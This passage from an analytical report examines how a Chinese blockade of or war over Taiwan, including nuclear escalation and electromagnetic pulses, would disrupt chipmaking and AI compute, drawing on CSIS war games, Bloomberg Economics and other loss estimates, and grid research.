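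Two more weeks of fuel in storage and rationing from the start would delay the crisis. Chip production then falls by half in week 12, and most economic activity stops in week 18. Under Taiwan's energy plans at the time of the study, the economy reaches the same crisis sooner, in week 7, because the plans replaced nuclear power and some coal with renewables and natural gas, which is hard to store. Taiwan closed its last nuclear plant in May 2025, too late for the team to change the main calculation, which therefore overstates the electricity supply by about 6% of normal capacity.

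Some ships got through in every run. When China only boarded ships and Taiwan kept its forces close to home, 13% of merchant ships arrived. Taiwan's navy and air force could defeat the boarding campaign if the government let them shoot, but not submarines and mines, which destroyed about 40% of inbound ships even when Taiwan made its greatest effort and the United States sent more munitions. Once American forces joined the fight against the submarines, electricity production was back to normal from week 7.

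Electricity fell further and recovered more slowly when the fighting at sea was heavier. CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) describes a run in which electricity dropped to 35% of its peacetime level before convoys restored it, and Taiwan and the United States each lost more than a hundred merchant ships. Some of the worst shortages came when China bombed the grid, because more fuel cannot help if the power stations and lines are broken. Two of the five free-play games escalated to missile strikes on the Chinese mainland, Guam and Japan.

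AI companies could face anything from a few weeks of reduced deliveries to a stoppage that outlasts the game's 20 weeks. The length depends mainly on whether the United States escorts ships and whether China attacks the grid. A chip buyer with two months of stock could wait out a short blockade. Another American think tank, FDD, reported on its own exercise in *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025). The report also treats time as decisive, concluding that Beijing expects patient pressure to cause a political collapse and that China's advantages shrink if Taiwan survives the first phase. Neither exercise can show how long Taiwan's government would hold out, and Cancian's team deliberately left that judgement to readers.

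### Nuclear use in the games

*Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian 2024) adds nuclear weapons to the invasion game. The team ran it 15 times with 85 participants. Five runs ended with China withdrawing from Taiwan, and five with a ceasefire that left China holding part of the island. Three ended in a nuclear exchange that killed hundreds of millions of people. One ended with the destruction of the Chinese forces on Taiwan, and one was unresolved when play stopped.

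Teams felt pressure to use nuclear weapons mostly when they were losing. China's invasion faced defeat in 12 runs, and in seven of them its players recommended a nuclear attack, often because they thought defeat could end Communist Party rule. One American team also used nuclear weapons first, because it mistakenly believed it was losing. All three catastrophic exchanges followed an American decision to retaliate against Chinese cities or against military and economic sites inside them.

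The retaliation that the authors consider least bad would still be terrible for chipmaking. In one run, the American team answered a Chinese nuclear attack by using fewer than ten nuclear weapons against Chinese forces on Taiwan. This restored the political status quo, but the weapons exploded on the same island as the chip plants. Two Chinese teams opened with a high-altitude explosion to create an electromagnetic pulse. The game did not test the physics that determines how such a pulse would affect electronics.

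The paper warns against inferring a 20% risk from three catastrophes in 15 runs, because the players acted as military commanders and the game largely left out the political leaders who would make the decision. Two 2024 exercises by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) are even weaker evidence of likelihood, because the organisers scripted the first Chinese nuclear strike to see how the American side would respond.

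In a newer exercise, Heritage Foundation (2026) found strong pressure to use nuclear weapons in the region, particularly on the coalition defending Taiwan, but reached the somewhat more optimistic conclusion that the two sides could avoid a large-scale strategic exchange. The CSIS results do not contradict this, as 12 of the 15 runs also avoided such an exchange, but the two reports differ on how far anyone should rely on that outcome.

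### How production could stop

Most of the ways a war could stop Taiwan's chip production would leave the buildings standing.

| Cause | Condition of the plant | What a restart requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting nearby | From misaligned machines to destroyed buildings | Recalibration at best, years of rebuilding at worst |
| Loss of power or water | Mostly intact, with more damage if the loss is sudden | Stable supplies, cleaning and test wafers |
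| Loss of data links | Intact | Repaired cables or a substitute link |
| Blocked imports or exports | Intact | Open ports and airports |
| Absent engineers | Intact | Their return, or years of training |
| Loss of foreign maintenance | Intact at first, then machines fail | Suppliers' staff, software and spare parts |
| Remote disabling | Probably intact | The supplier's cooperation |
| Demolition | Destroyed | New machines and perhaps new buildings |

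Chips are easier to get past a blockade than coal or gas because they are light and valuable enough to send by air. Cancian assumes that production can continue if aircraft still carry finished chips out and bring chemicals in. Some of those chemicals are too dangerous for ordinary civilian flights, so governments would have to waive the rules or use military aircraft. The flights would also need crews willing to enter a war zone and insurers willing to cover them.

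A plant that has the printing masks for an existing processor can keep making it without an internet connection, but new designs and remote help from equipment makers arrive through undersea cables. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the company's plants inoperable because they depend on real-time connections with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software.

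The loss of engineers could turn a short stoppage into a long one. Some would join their military units or stay home with their families, and could return when the fighting stopped. Others might leave Taiwan for good. The engineers know how to keep thousands of machines working together at high yields, and TSMC's slow start in Arizona suggests that new staff cannot learn this quickly, even in peacetime.

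Past accidents suggest that a plant would recover in weeks or months if it shut down in an orderly way and was not damaged. But no advanced plant has gone without power through a long blockade. Damp and dust could damage machines that a brief outage would not harm, and maintenance crews would have to inspect every line before production resumed.

Recovery also depends on who controls Taiwan afterwards. If Taiwan stayed autonomous, foreign suppliers would have every reason to send people and parts, and an undamaged plant could take months to restart. If China took over undamaged plants, the American, Dutch and Japanese governments would probably forbid their companies to help, and the plants could remain largely idle.

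### The proposal to destroy the plants

In *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris doubted that the United States could reliably deter an invasion of Taiwan by threatening to fight. They proposed that the United States and Taiwan instead make Taiwan not worth conquering, above all by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. Chinese industry would then lose its most important supplier in the middle of a war. McKinney and Harris also suggested plans to evacuate skilled chip workers, and a mechanism that would destroy the plants automatically once an invasion was confirmed.

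The automatic mechanism makes the threat to destroy the plants more credible. Once Chinese troops had landed, deterrence would have failed and Taiwan would gain little by destroying its most valuable industry, so Beijing could reasonably expect it to hesitate. But Taiwan would also lose the chance to stop the destruction, so a false alarm could wipe out the plants, which is the loss chip buyers fear most.

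Taiwanese officials rejected the idea. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, said in 2022 that there was no need to blow up the plants, because TSMC could not produce advanced chips without foreign components and equipment. Chiu Kuo-cheng, then defence minister, said in 2023 that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone destroying Taiwanese facilities. An American threat to bomb the plants could also damage Taiwan's trust in the United States, on which its willingness to resist partly depends.

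Chen's argument is strong for the most advanced chips but weaker for older ones, because China already runs many plants with similar equipment and could probably keep some captured production lines working. China could also learn from captured documents and machines, even if it never restarted the machines.

Remote disabling would deny China the machines without explosives. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely shut down the EUV machines it had supplied to TSMC. The machines also need frequent servicing and would soon stop working without ASML's parts. Public reporting does not establish whether a shutdown would work after an invader had cut the plant's connections, or how easily engineers could reverse it. If ASML could restore the machines later, a shutdown would do far less lasting harm to the world's chip supply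 than demolition.

Neither version helps much against a blockade. China would not occupy the plants, so neither would deny it anything, and Taiwan would need the plants intact to recover.

### Do chips deter an invasion?

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name. The theory is that China will not attack Taiwan because it would lose the chips its own economy needs. In a second version, the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs the chips too.

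China depends on Taiwanese chips. Trade experts told Cancian's team that Chinese factories turn them into cars, appliances and other goods worth far more than the chips, which is one reason China might let cross-strait trade continue during a blockade. China depends less on Taiwan for advanced AI processors, because American export controls already restrict which ones Chinese companies can buy. Any protection this dependence gives Taiwan therefore comes more from ordinary chips than from those used to train leading AI models.

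The theory also depends on China believing that it could not capture the industry. This is the best-supported premise, because there are many ways to stop a plant from operating, but some people in China have been more hopeful about capturing it. Chen Wenling, chief economist at a Chinese government-linked think tank, argued in 2022 that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

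The most doubtful premise is that losing the chips would outweigh what Beijing hopes to gain. The Communist Party has claimed Taiwan since 1949, long before TSMC was founded in 1987. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 ties the use of force to Taiwan's political status. Lonnie Henley, a former American defence intelligence officer whom Cancian quotes, expects an attack "despite the enormous cost" if Beijing decides that peaceful unification has become impossible. The same objection applies to *Broken Nest*, which proposes deterring Beijing by threatening a loss it may already have accepted.

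War games offer some support for this objection, because teams playing China risked nuclear war to avoid defeat. But those players were informed outsiders guessing how Chinese leaders would act. The blockade game had no participants from China. According to Vermilion China's *Struggling Through the Problem Set*, the 25 experts who met at Syracuse University in August 2025 to plan an invasion from Beijing's side were academics, policy analysts and current and former American officials.

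In the American version of the shield, dependence on Taiwan's chips gives Washington a reason to prevent a war, but fighting one could wreck the plants it wants to protect. TSMC's expansion in Arizona will also gradually reduce that dependence.

If TSMC's plants in Taiwan stopped, American developers would lose their main source of new processors, while Chinese developers, who already have to rely more on domestic chips, would lose less. A Chinese leader who thought AI would decide the balance of power might even see an advantage in this. But the advantage would be extremely expensive, since China would also lose the Taiwanese chips it uses in its exports and much of its foreign trade.

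## Economic models: the cost of a war or blockade over Taiwan

Economists' estimates of the cost if a conflict stopped Taiwan's chip plants differ several-fold. For a blockade, they range from about $2 trillion to nearly $6 trillion a year, and the best-known estimate for a war is $10.6 trillion. Much of the difference comes from what each study counts as a loss.

Bloomberg Economics published the most detailed public model in February 2026. It covers five possible paths for relations across the Taiwan Strait over the next five years, from a war between the United States and China to a lasting peace. In each case the economic effects spread through chip supply, trade and financial markets.

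### From missing chips to lost output

Losing Taiwan's production would remove 62% of the world's supply of the most advanced logic chips and 31% of the less advanced ones. Bloomberg assumes that in a war China would also stop exporting chips, which would remove another 32% of the capacity for older types. Export controls, blocked shipping and the loss of Taiwanese materials and packaging would make the shortage worse.

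Bloomberg's central assumption is that output in the industries that use chips falls in line with the chip supply. It treats chips as "golden screws", the supply-chain term for parts that can halt a whole production line. Under a blockade, losing 62% of advanced chips cuts the output of advanced electronics, such as smartphones, by 60%. Losing 31% of less advanced chips cuts the output of cars and home electronics by 30%. In a war, output outside China falls by 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for cars and home electronics. Output in China's factories falls by only 30%, because China keeps the chips it no longer exports.

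Industries that use chips directly account for 5.3% of the world's value added, or almost $6 trillion a year. Value added is what an industry sells minus what it buys from other industries, and its total across all industries is roughly GDP. Cutting these industries by 30% to 60% would therefore remove 1.6% to 3.2% of world output. Bloomberg estimates that a blockade would cut world output by 5.3%, so at least two percentage points must come from effects elsewhere in the economy.

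Economists trace many of those effects with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. In a simple example, carmakers spend $20 on metal for every $100 of cars, and metal producers spend $30 on energy for every $100 of metal. If car output falls by $100 million, metal orders fall by $20 million and energy orders by $6 million. The energy companies then buy less, and each round of lost orders is smaller than the one before.

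Matrix algebra adds up all the rounds at once. If x is a list of every industry's output, f is a list of sales to final buyers, and A is a table of the inputs each industry needs per dollar of output, then x = Ax + f, so x = (I − A)⁻¹f, where I is the identity matrix. Lowering the entry for cars in f shows how far output falls in every other industry. Economists then sum only the value added that each industry loses, to avoid counting the same metal twice.

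These tables are too coarse to trace AI processors into servers. Bloomberg's chip-using industries are broad groups such as "computers, electronics and optical products". The OECD, which compiles the data, has also produced tables that treat chips as a separate industry, and the working paper *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* describes them. But even these tables group all chips together, from AI processors to the cheapest chips in washing machines.

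### Trade and financial shocks

In Bloomberg's war scenario, trade between the United States and China stops, and China and America's allies impose 50% tariffs on each other's goods. In the blockade scenario, the tariffs are 50% between the United States and China and 25% between China and the allies. Bloomberg uses tariffs to represent every kind of economic pressure, including financial sanctions, export bans and limits on investment. The war scenario also reduces the capacity of ports in China, Japan, South Korea and South-East Asia, and a shipping model covering 1,380 ports shows which goods would be stranded.

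Many industries would suffer from both the chip shortage and the loss of trade. To avoid double counting, Bloomberg applies only the larger of the two shocks to each industry. For example, if a car plant has chips for only 35% of its usual output, a port closure does not add to the loss of the other 65%. But this rule can understate the total loss, since the plant might also struggle to export the cars it still makes.

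The financial shock is a jump in the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to move. The VIX rises by five standard deviations in a war and by two under a blockade. A statistical model based on past data then estimates how output in each country responds. Bloomberg compares the five-standard-deviation rise with the spike after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The VIX peaked at about 36 that March, well below the levels above 80 it reached in 2008 and 2020. A war between the world's two largest economies would probably frighten investors more than the invasion of Ukraine did, and Bloomberg accepts that the shock could be larger than its model implies.

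Finance also contributes little to the total. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* attributes 15.5 percentage points of South Korea's loss to chips, 6 to trade and 1.5 to finance. The newspaper describes these figures as declines in separate industries, but they add up to exactly 23, so they are almost certainly shares of the total loss.

### The results

| Economy | War: first-year loss of GDP | Blockade: first-year loss of GDP |
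|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% ($10.6 trillion) | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% (assumed) | 12.5% |
| South Korea | 23% | – |
| Japan | 14.7% | – |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| European Union | 10.9% | – |
| India | 8% | – |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| United Kingdom | 6.1% | – |

The figure for Taiwan in a war is an assumption taken from other modern conflicts, so it doesn't test the model. The 12.5% loss for a blockade looks much too low. In the CSIS calculation for a total blockade, Taiwan's electricity falls to 24% of normal by the ninth week, and an economy with so little power for most of a year would surely lose more than an eighth of its output. Correcting this would barely change the world total, because Taiwan produces less than 1% of world output and affects other economies mainly through its chips.

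Compared with a blockade, a war would double the American loss but add little to China's. In a war, China would keep its own chips at home, which would shield its factories from part of the extra shortage. A further rise in tensions short of a major crisis would cost China 0.6% of its GDP and the world 0.2%.

Some products would be hit much harder than others. Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales, because only Taiwan makes the processors iPhones need. Revenue from personal computers would fall by 30% to 40%, since Intel has over 70% of that processor market and might fill part of the gap. Taiwan supplies about 18% of the chips that carmakers use, so up to 1.9 million vehicles from BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen would be at risk in 2026. That number would fall to about 1 million in 2030 as more advanced plants open in the United States and Europe.

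AI processors are closer to the iPhone than to the personal computer in their dependence on Taiwan. Taiwan probably makes more than 62% of them, so deliveries of new AI compute could fall by more than advanced electronics do in the model. GDP figures give little indication of this because they also include other goods, such as cars and phones.

In the first version of its model, from January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated a similar loss for the world but a larger one for China. It estimated that a war would cost 10.2% of world output, with an 85% cut in advanced electronics. *Costly Conflict*, from the United States Institute of Peace, gives China's loss in that version as 16.7%, compared with 11% in the current one. Bloomberg has since changed how it models trade, so the lower figure is poor evidence that China has become less vulnerable.

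### What other studies count

In 2022, the consultancy Rhodium Group asked a narrower question and so reached a much smaller number. Its report, *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, estimates that a blockade would put "well over two trillion dollars" of economic activity at risk. Companies that depend on Taiwanese chips could lose $1.6 trillion in annual revenue, about $565 billion of Taiwan's other trade would be exposed, and a shortage of trade finance could disrupt $270 billion of trade with China.

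These sums measure revenue, not lost GDP. Revenue includes the cost of parts, so a phone company that loses $1,000 in sales might lose only $300 of value added, with the rest spread among its suppliers. Rhodium also left out sanctions, military escalation and all knock-on effects, and called its total a minimum. In *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), two Rhodium analysts, Logan Wright and Charlie Vest, describe the same work as estimating a "cost" of at least $2–3 trillion, which makes the figure look more comparable with Bloomberg's than it is.

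The *Global Peace Index 2023*, by the Institute for Economics and Peace, an Australian think tank, estimates how much a blockade of Taiwan would reduce world output, counting only the effects of lost trade. It assumes that a blockade cuts every country's trade with Taiwan by 40%, and that trade with China falls by 20% for OECD members and 15% for other countries. In its model, each drop in trade equal to 1% of GDP reduces output by 1.25%. The estimated loss in the first year is $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output.

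IEP's estimate that Taiwan would lose 40% of its GDP can be checked by hand. Taiwan's trade, measured in value added, equals 79% of its GDP. Losing 40% of that trade is a loss of 31.6% of GDP, and multiplying by 1.25 gives 39.5%. The multiplier is the midpoint of a range from 0.5 to 2 in earlier research. Using the ends of that range would change the world total to about $1.1 trillion or $4.3 trillion.

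IEP's estimate of the worldwide loss from a blockade is about half of Bloomberg's, but its estimate of Taiwan's loss is three times as large. IEP's model treats a dollar of chips like a dollar of any other good, so it captures what Taiwan loses when it is cut off from trade but misses most of the damage to factories that run short of chips. IEP's website, Vision of Humanity, has since added an estimate of $10 trillion for a full-scale conflict, but it does not show how the institute calculated it.

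The highest published estimate for the United States comes from a confidential study that the consultancy McKinsey wrote in 2022 for the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. According to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, the study estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and Chinese output by 16%, or $2.8 trillion. The American figure is higher than Bloomberg's for a war. Outsiders cannot check the method, and the association's members were seeking government subsidies for American chip plants at the time, so this estimate deserves less weight than those with published assumptions.

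An academic model gives by far the smallest loss. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026) simulates the closure of shipping routes in a network of 87 economies with 50 industries each. Closing the Strait of Malacca, the waters around Taiwan and the Korea Strait together reduces world GDP by about 0.4%. The loss is small partly because most of the cargo can take a longer route. The model also does not reduce Taiwan's chip exports, because they travel by air. The result is a good guide to the cost of blocked sea lanes if the chip plants kept working and aircraft kept flying, which is a very different case from Bloomberg's air and sea blockade.

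| Study | Scenario | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade | Activity at risk, per year | More than $2 trillion |
| McKinsey, 2022, reported by Mickle | Loss of Taiwan's chips | National output | US 11%, China 16% |
| IEP, 2023 | Blockade | Output lost through trade | $2.7 trillion (2.8% of world output) |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Blockade | GDP lost in the first year | 5.3% of world output (about $5.9 trillion) |
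| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | War | GDP lost in the first year | $10.6 trillion (9.6% of world output) |
| Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026 | East Asian straits closed to ships | Output lost through missing inputs and orders | 0.4% of world output |

### How time changes the cost

The same shortage can cost ten times as much in the short run as in the long run. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) illustrates this with a 5% loss of chips. The world spends about $500 billion a year on chips and uses them in products worth about $5 trillion. In the long run, buyers find other suppliers and pay roughly 5% more, which costs $25 billion. In the short run there are no other suppliers, so 5% of the final products are not made, a loss of $250 billion.

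By the short-run rule, losing 30% to 60% of the world's chips would cost $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion a year, which is in the same range as the Rhodium and IEP totals. Bloomberg's $5.9 trillion estimate is higher partly because it also includes the effects of tariffs and a financial shock.

Some models come closer to the long-run view. A working paper for the US International Trade Commission, summarised by ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, found that a major disruption in Taiwan could raise the price of logic chips in the United States by 59%. A manufacturer that puts $100 of chips into a $1,000 machine would pay $59 more per machine, which it could bear, but it would lose the whole sale if the chips were unavailable at any price.

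Evidence from past disasters supports the short-run view for at least the first year. Elliott and Jackson cite research on the 2011 earthquake in Japan, which found that damage in the affected area reduced national growth by less than 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers included shortages that spread through supply chains, the total rose to 0.47 points. The effect on customers and suppliers faded slowly over the following year.

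For simplicity, Bloomberg assumes that the blockade lasts a year. It expects a real one to end much sooner, and a war to end after perhaps a few months. The damage would not shrink in proportion, because chip plants need time to restart. Suppose a blockade lasts 13 weeks, the plants need another 12 to recover, and stocks cover the first 8 weeks of missing deliveries. Factories would then be short of chips for 17 weeks, or about a third of a year. A third of Bloomberg's annual loss is about 1.7% of world output, or $1.9 trillion.

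Wright and Vest argue that investors would tolerate a good deal of escalation, but that costs would rise sharply once war looked inevitable and they moved their money. A blockade that seemed likely to end peacefully could therefore do much less than half the damage of one that seemed likely to lead to war.

### Could companies adapt?

Stockpiles of chips could reduce the loss more than their size suggests. If 62% of supply disappears for a year, buyers would lack about 7.4 months' worth of chips. A two-month stockpile would cover more than a quarter of that and reduce the average shortfall from 62% to about 45%. Bloomberg expects stockpiles to run out within weeks, whereas the McKinsey study found that many of the largest American technology companies could keep operating for several months. Both may be right, since a company with plenty of one chip can still run out of another.

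Manufacturers could also save scarce chips for their most valuable products. For example, a company might normally sell 50 phones at $1,000 and 50 at $200, all with the same chip. If it receives 40% of its usual chips and cuts production of both models equally, it loses 60% of its revenue. If it makes only the expensive phone, it loses a third. Elliott and Jackson expect such choices to lower the cost over time, by an amount that depends on how much the products vary in value.

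The opposite could happen if nearly every product contains at least one irreplaceable Taiwanese chip. For example, a car that needs 1,000 chips cannot be finished with 999. Bloomberg's extreme case, in which a war reduces world output by more than 15%, represents this possibility.

The chip shortage of 2021 suggests that Bloomberg's main estimate is not wildly exaggerated. Brian Deese, then director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the shortage had taken a percentage point off the American economy, according to Fortune (2022). He was promoting chip subsidies at the time, so his figure may be too high. Rhodium found that car production fell by about 13% in Europe and nearly 20% in Germany. Yet chipmakers sold a record number of chips that year, and there was a shortage only because demand grew faster. If that shortage cost 1% of American output, losing Taiwan's chips altogether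 could plausibly cost the 3.2% that Bloomberg estimates for a blockade.

### The comparison with the Strait of Hormuz

The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz tested how well the world economy adapts when a vital supply stops. In October, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that the closure would have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had adjusted (Xinhua, *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct*, 2026). New routes for Gulf oil, more production elsewhere, the use of stockpiles and the economy's lower dependence on oil reduced the loss to about 0.3 points.

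Adaptation therefore reduced the damage by about two-thirds. If it worked equally well for chips, Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade would fall from 5.3% to about 1.8%. But Taiwanese chips are much harder to replace than oil, and Chatham House expects building other sources of supply to take decades. Oil stocks are also running down, and the IMF warned that they were approaching levels at which prices could jump.

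Chatham House argued in April that a Taiwan crisis would have a "far more devastating impact" than the Hormuz closure, but it relied on Bloomberg's estimates, so its article does not independently support them. In a rough comparison with the IMF's later figures for the Hormuz closure, Bloomberg's estimated loss from a blockade is about 18 times the IMF's estimate after adaptation and about six times its estimate before adaptation. The second comparison is fairer because Bloomberg also assumes that companies find few ways around the shortage.

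Veetil and Vemmarath rank the two regions in the opposite order, estimating a loss of 2.8% of world GDP for Hormuz alone. Their model measures the effect of blocked ships and leaves Taiwan's chip exports intact, so the result doesn't contradict Chatham House. Their estimate for Hormuz is also three times the IMF's figure before adaptation, partly because they model a sustained closure with fixed prices and no use of reserves. Bloomberg's assumption about chips is similarly rigid, which is a reason to suspect that it overstates the loss for products whose chips other companies can make.

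### Costs that Bloomberg leaves out

Bloomberg's estimate for the United States excludes Chinese export bans on critical minerals and the magnets made from them, though Bloomberg expects such bans to follow immediately. Elliott and Jackson use these materials as an example of how a country can stop production abroad by giving up far less valuable production at home. The extra loss would depend on which industries run short. American car output already falls 65% in the war scenario, so a magnet shortage that would otherwise halve it might add little. The bans would do more damage in industries that need few Taiwanese chips, and they could continue after chip deliveries resumed.

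Tariffs are also an imperfect substitute for sanctions. A 50% tariff on a $100 part adds $50 to the cost of a machine that may sell for $30,000, and the manufacturer pays it, whereas an export ban on the same part stops production of the machine. In 2023, the Atlantic Council and Rhodium estimated that full sanctions on China by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, would put $3 trillion in trade and financial flows at risk, Magnier reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Like Rhodium's earlier total, this figure counts what is at risk, so it shouldn't simply be added to Bloomberg's estimate of lost GDP.

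The choice of tariffs probably matters more for a blockade than for a war. CSIS's *Scared Strait* argues that "the conflict is the sanction", because investors' reaction to a war would far exceed the effect of financial sanctions, at least at first. Damage to the real economy would appear more slowly, and financial distress alone would seriously harm it only if the crisis lasted a long time.

The use of nuclear weapons is the largest omission. If a war destroyed cities or power grids, tables of what industries bought from one another in 2022 would no longer describe the economy, so scaling up Bloomberg's loss estimate would not give a meaningful figure.

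### How far the American economy depends on AI spending

Bloomberg also leaves out a collapse in AI investment, an omission that has grown since February. In the third quarter of 2026, the American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4%, business investment at 12.7%, and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). A war over Taiwan would cut off many of the chips for that equipment.

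Estimates of AI's contribution to US growth vary. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) attributed a third of growth to AI. In November, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, put the contribution of AI-related investment at about 1.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

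Such figures can exaggerate the direct loss from a slump, because the United States imports much of the equipment. If a company buys $100 of servers and $80 of that goes abroad, investment rises by $100 but GDP rises by only $20, so GDP loses only $20 if the servers never arrive. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth in the third quarter as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

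Chinn's comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs people in the United States and would stop without chips to install. But AI projects have drawn builders and money away from other work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes a 3.3% fall in housing investment partly to data centres. Some of those builders could eventually return to building homes, though probably not in the first months of a war.

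AI also affects the wider economy through share prices. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that stock market gains are driving consumer spending, which grew at a 3.8% rate, and that this leaves the economy exposed to a collapse in AI shares. The largest American technology companies make up more than 30% of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. TSMC's ten biggest customers were together worth $14 trillion in February.

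If those ten companies lost 40% of their value, shareholders would lose $5.6 trillion. Economists often assume that people cut their annual spending by a few cents for each dollar of lost wealth. At three cents, annual spending would fall by roughly $168 billion, or about half a percent of American GDP. The effect on the United States would be smaller to the extent that foreigners own the shares, and larger if other shares fell too.

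The IMF has modelled an AI slump without a war. In its January scenario, a moderate correction in AI share prices and tighter credit would cut world growth by about 0.4 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. The IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warned that lower expectations of AI profits could reduce investment and cause an "abrupt correction" in markets. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that by October the AI boom was offsetting much of the damage from expensive oil and gas. A slump would therefore now remove one of the main supports for growth.

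Adding the IMF's 0.4 points to Bloomberg's global estimate of 9.6% for a war would barely change the total. But the IMF's scenario is a loss of confidence in which companies can still buy chips, whereas in a Taiwan war many could not buy them at any price. The effect would also be concentrated in the United States and China, which account for more than three-quarters of the net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. Bloomberg's estimate of 6.6% for the United States is therefore more likely than its global estimate to understate this effect.

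## Physical models: what nuclear escalation would do to computing

Economists leave nuclear weapons out of their models of a Taiwan war, so most of the evidence on nuclear escalation comes from physicists, climate scientists and a few researchers who study industrial collapse. No published model seems to trace the effects of a nuclear war through to AI compute. *Global Nuclear Effects* (Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams, 2025), a paper for the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, says that researchers still need to study how prolonged failures of power grids and data centres would affect economies that rely on AI.

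"Nuclear war" can mean several events that would harm computing in different ways. In each of the four cases below, the effect on AI computing power is inferred from the physical or economic damage.

| Case | Main route to AI compute | What researchers have estimated | What is inferred here |
|---|---|---|---|
| One explosion far from the supply chain | Disrupted trade and fear of another explosion | Local casualties and damage | All effects on chips and data centres |
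| High-altitude explosion over an industrial region | Electrical surges and power failure | The pulse and its effect on the transmission grid | Damage to servers and chipmaking machines |
| Regional nuclear war | Lost industry, then cooling and food shortages | Soot, climate, crops and industrial output | The effect on chip deliveries |
| Large exchange between major powers | Destruction, then the collapse of industry and trade | The same, plus the food trade | Whether any advanced chipmaking continues |

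### A single explosion far from the supply chain

A nuclear weapon used thousands of kilometres from any chip plant would not physically damage the world's processors or the machines that make them. One burning city would almost certainly release too little soot to change the global climate. The local damage would still be enormous. *End time economics* (Jehn, 2026) cites an estimate from the British non-profit Article 36 that a 100-kiloton weapon could plausibly kill or injure around 300,000 people.

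Stoutland and colleagues think even limited use of nuclear weapons could shake the world economy, and point to the disruption caused by a single ship stuck in the Suez Canal. But that ship was free after six days. A nuclear explosion would differ mainly in what people expected to happen next. Airlines and insurers might avoid a much larger area than the weapon had damaged, and engineers might leave cities they thought were in danger. If no second explosion followed, chip deliveries would probably recover within weeks, though this is a guess because most studies model large attacks. The University of Maryland received a grant in March 2025 to study how limited use would damage infrastructure and institutions.

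Where nuclear weapons explode matters more to the supply of AI computing power than how many are used. Article 36 notes that companies in the same industry often cluster together, so one explosion could disrupt a whole sector. Few industries are as clustered as advanced chipmaking. In the CSIS war game that ended with fewer than ten American nuclear weapons exploding on Taiwan, those weapons could have done more damage to AI than a larger number exploding elsewhere.

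### A high-altitude explosion over an industrial region

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere harms almost nobody directly. Its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, and they give off a burst of radio energy as they turn. The burst can reach everything within line of sight, an area that may be more than a thousand kilometres across. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away.

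Engineers divide the electromagnetic pulse into three parts. The strengths below come from *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019), a presentation by an engineer at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for American electricity companies. These strengths apply to the worst location on the ground, and most places would receive a weaker pulse.

| Part of the pulse | Duration | Strength | What it can damage |
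|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (E1) | Less than a microsecond | 50,000 volts per metre | Electronics and the insulation on power lines |
| Intermediate (E2) | Up to about a second | 100 volts per metre | Much the same as nearby lightning; EPRI expects no effect on the transmission grid |
| Slow (E3) | Seconds to minutes | Tens of volts per kilometre | Grid stability and possibly large transformers |

The fast part can strike electronics directly or, as EPRI explains, create surges in the cables connected to them. Lightning protection may react too slowly to stop it, because the pulse peaks within a few billionths of a second. The slow part has a far weaker field, but the voltage it produces adds up along a power line. A field of 20 volts per kilometre puts 4,000 volts across a 200-kilometre line, but only 2 volts across a 100-metre cable inside a data centre. The slow part therefore threatens the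 grid much more than the servers it powers.

Experts disagree about how long the power would stay off. In 2008 the EMP Commission, which the US Congress set up to study the threat, concluded that an attack could nearly halt the American economy. According to Stoutland and colleagues, it warned that a slow recovery could leave people bartering for goods, and that several powerful explosions could irreversibly damage society.

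EPRI (2019) reached a less alarming conclusion after three years of laboratory tests and modelling, using scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The study found that a pulse could damage many of the grid's electronics and cause a regional voltage collapse, in which the grid loses voltage and shuts down. But Power Magazine reports that the results did not support warnings of a nationwide blackout lasting many months or years.

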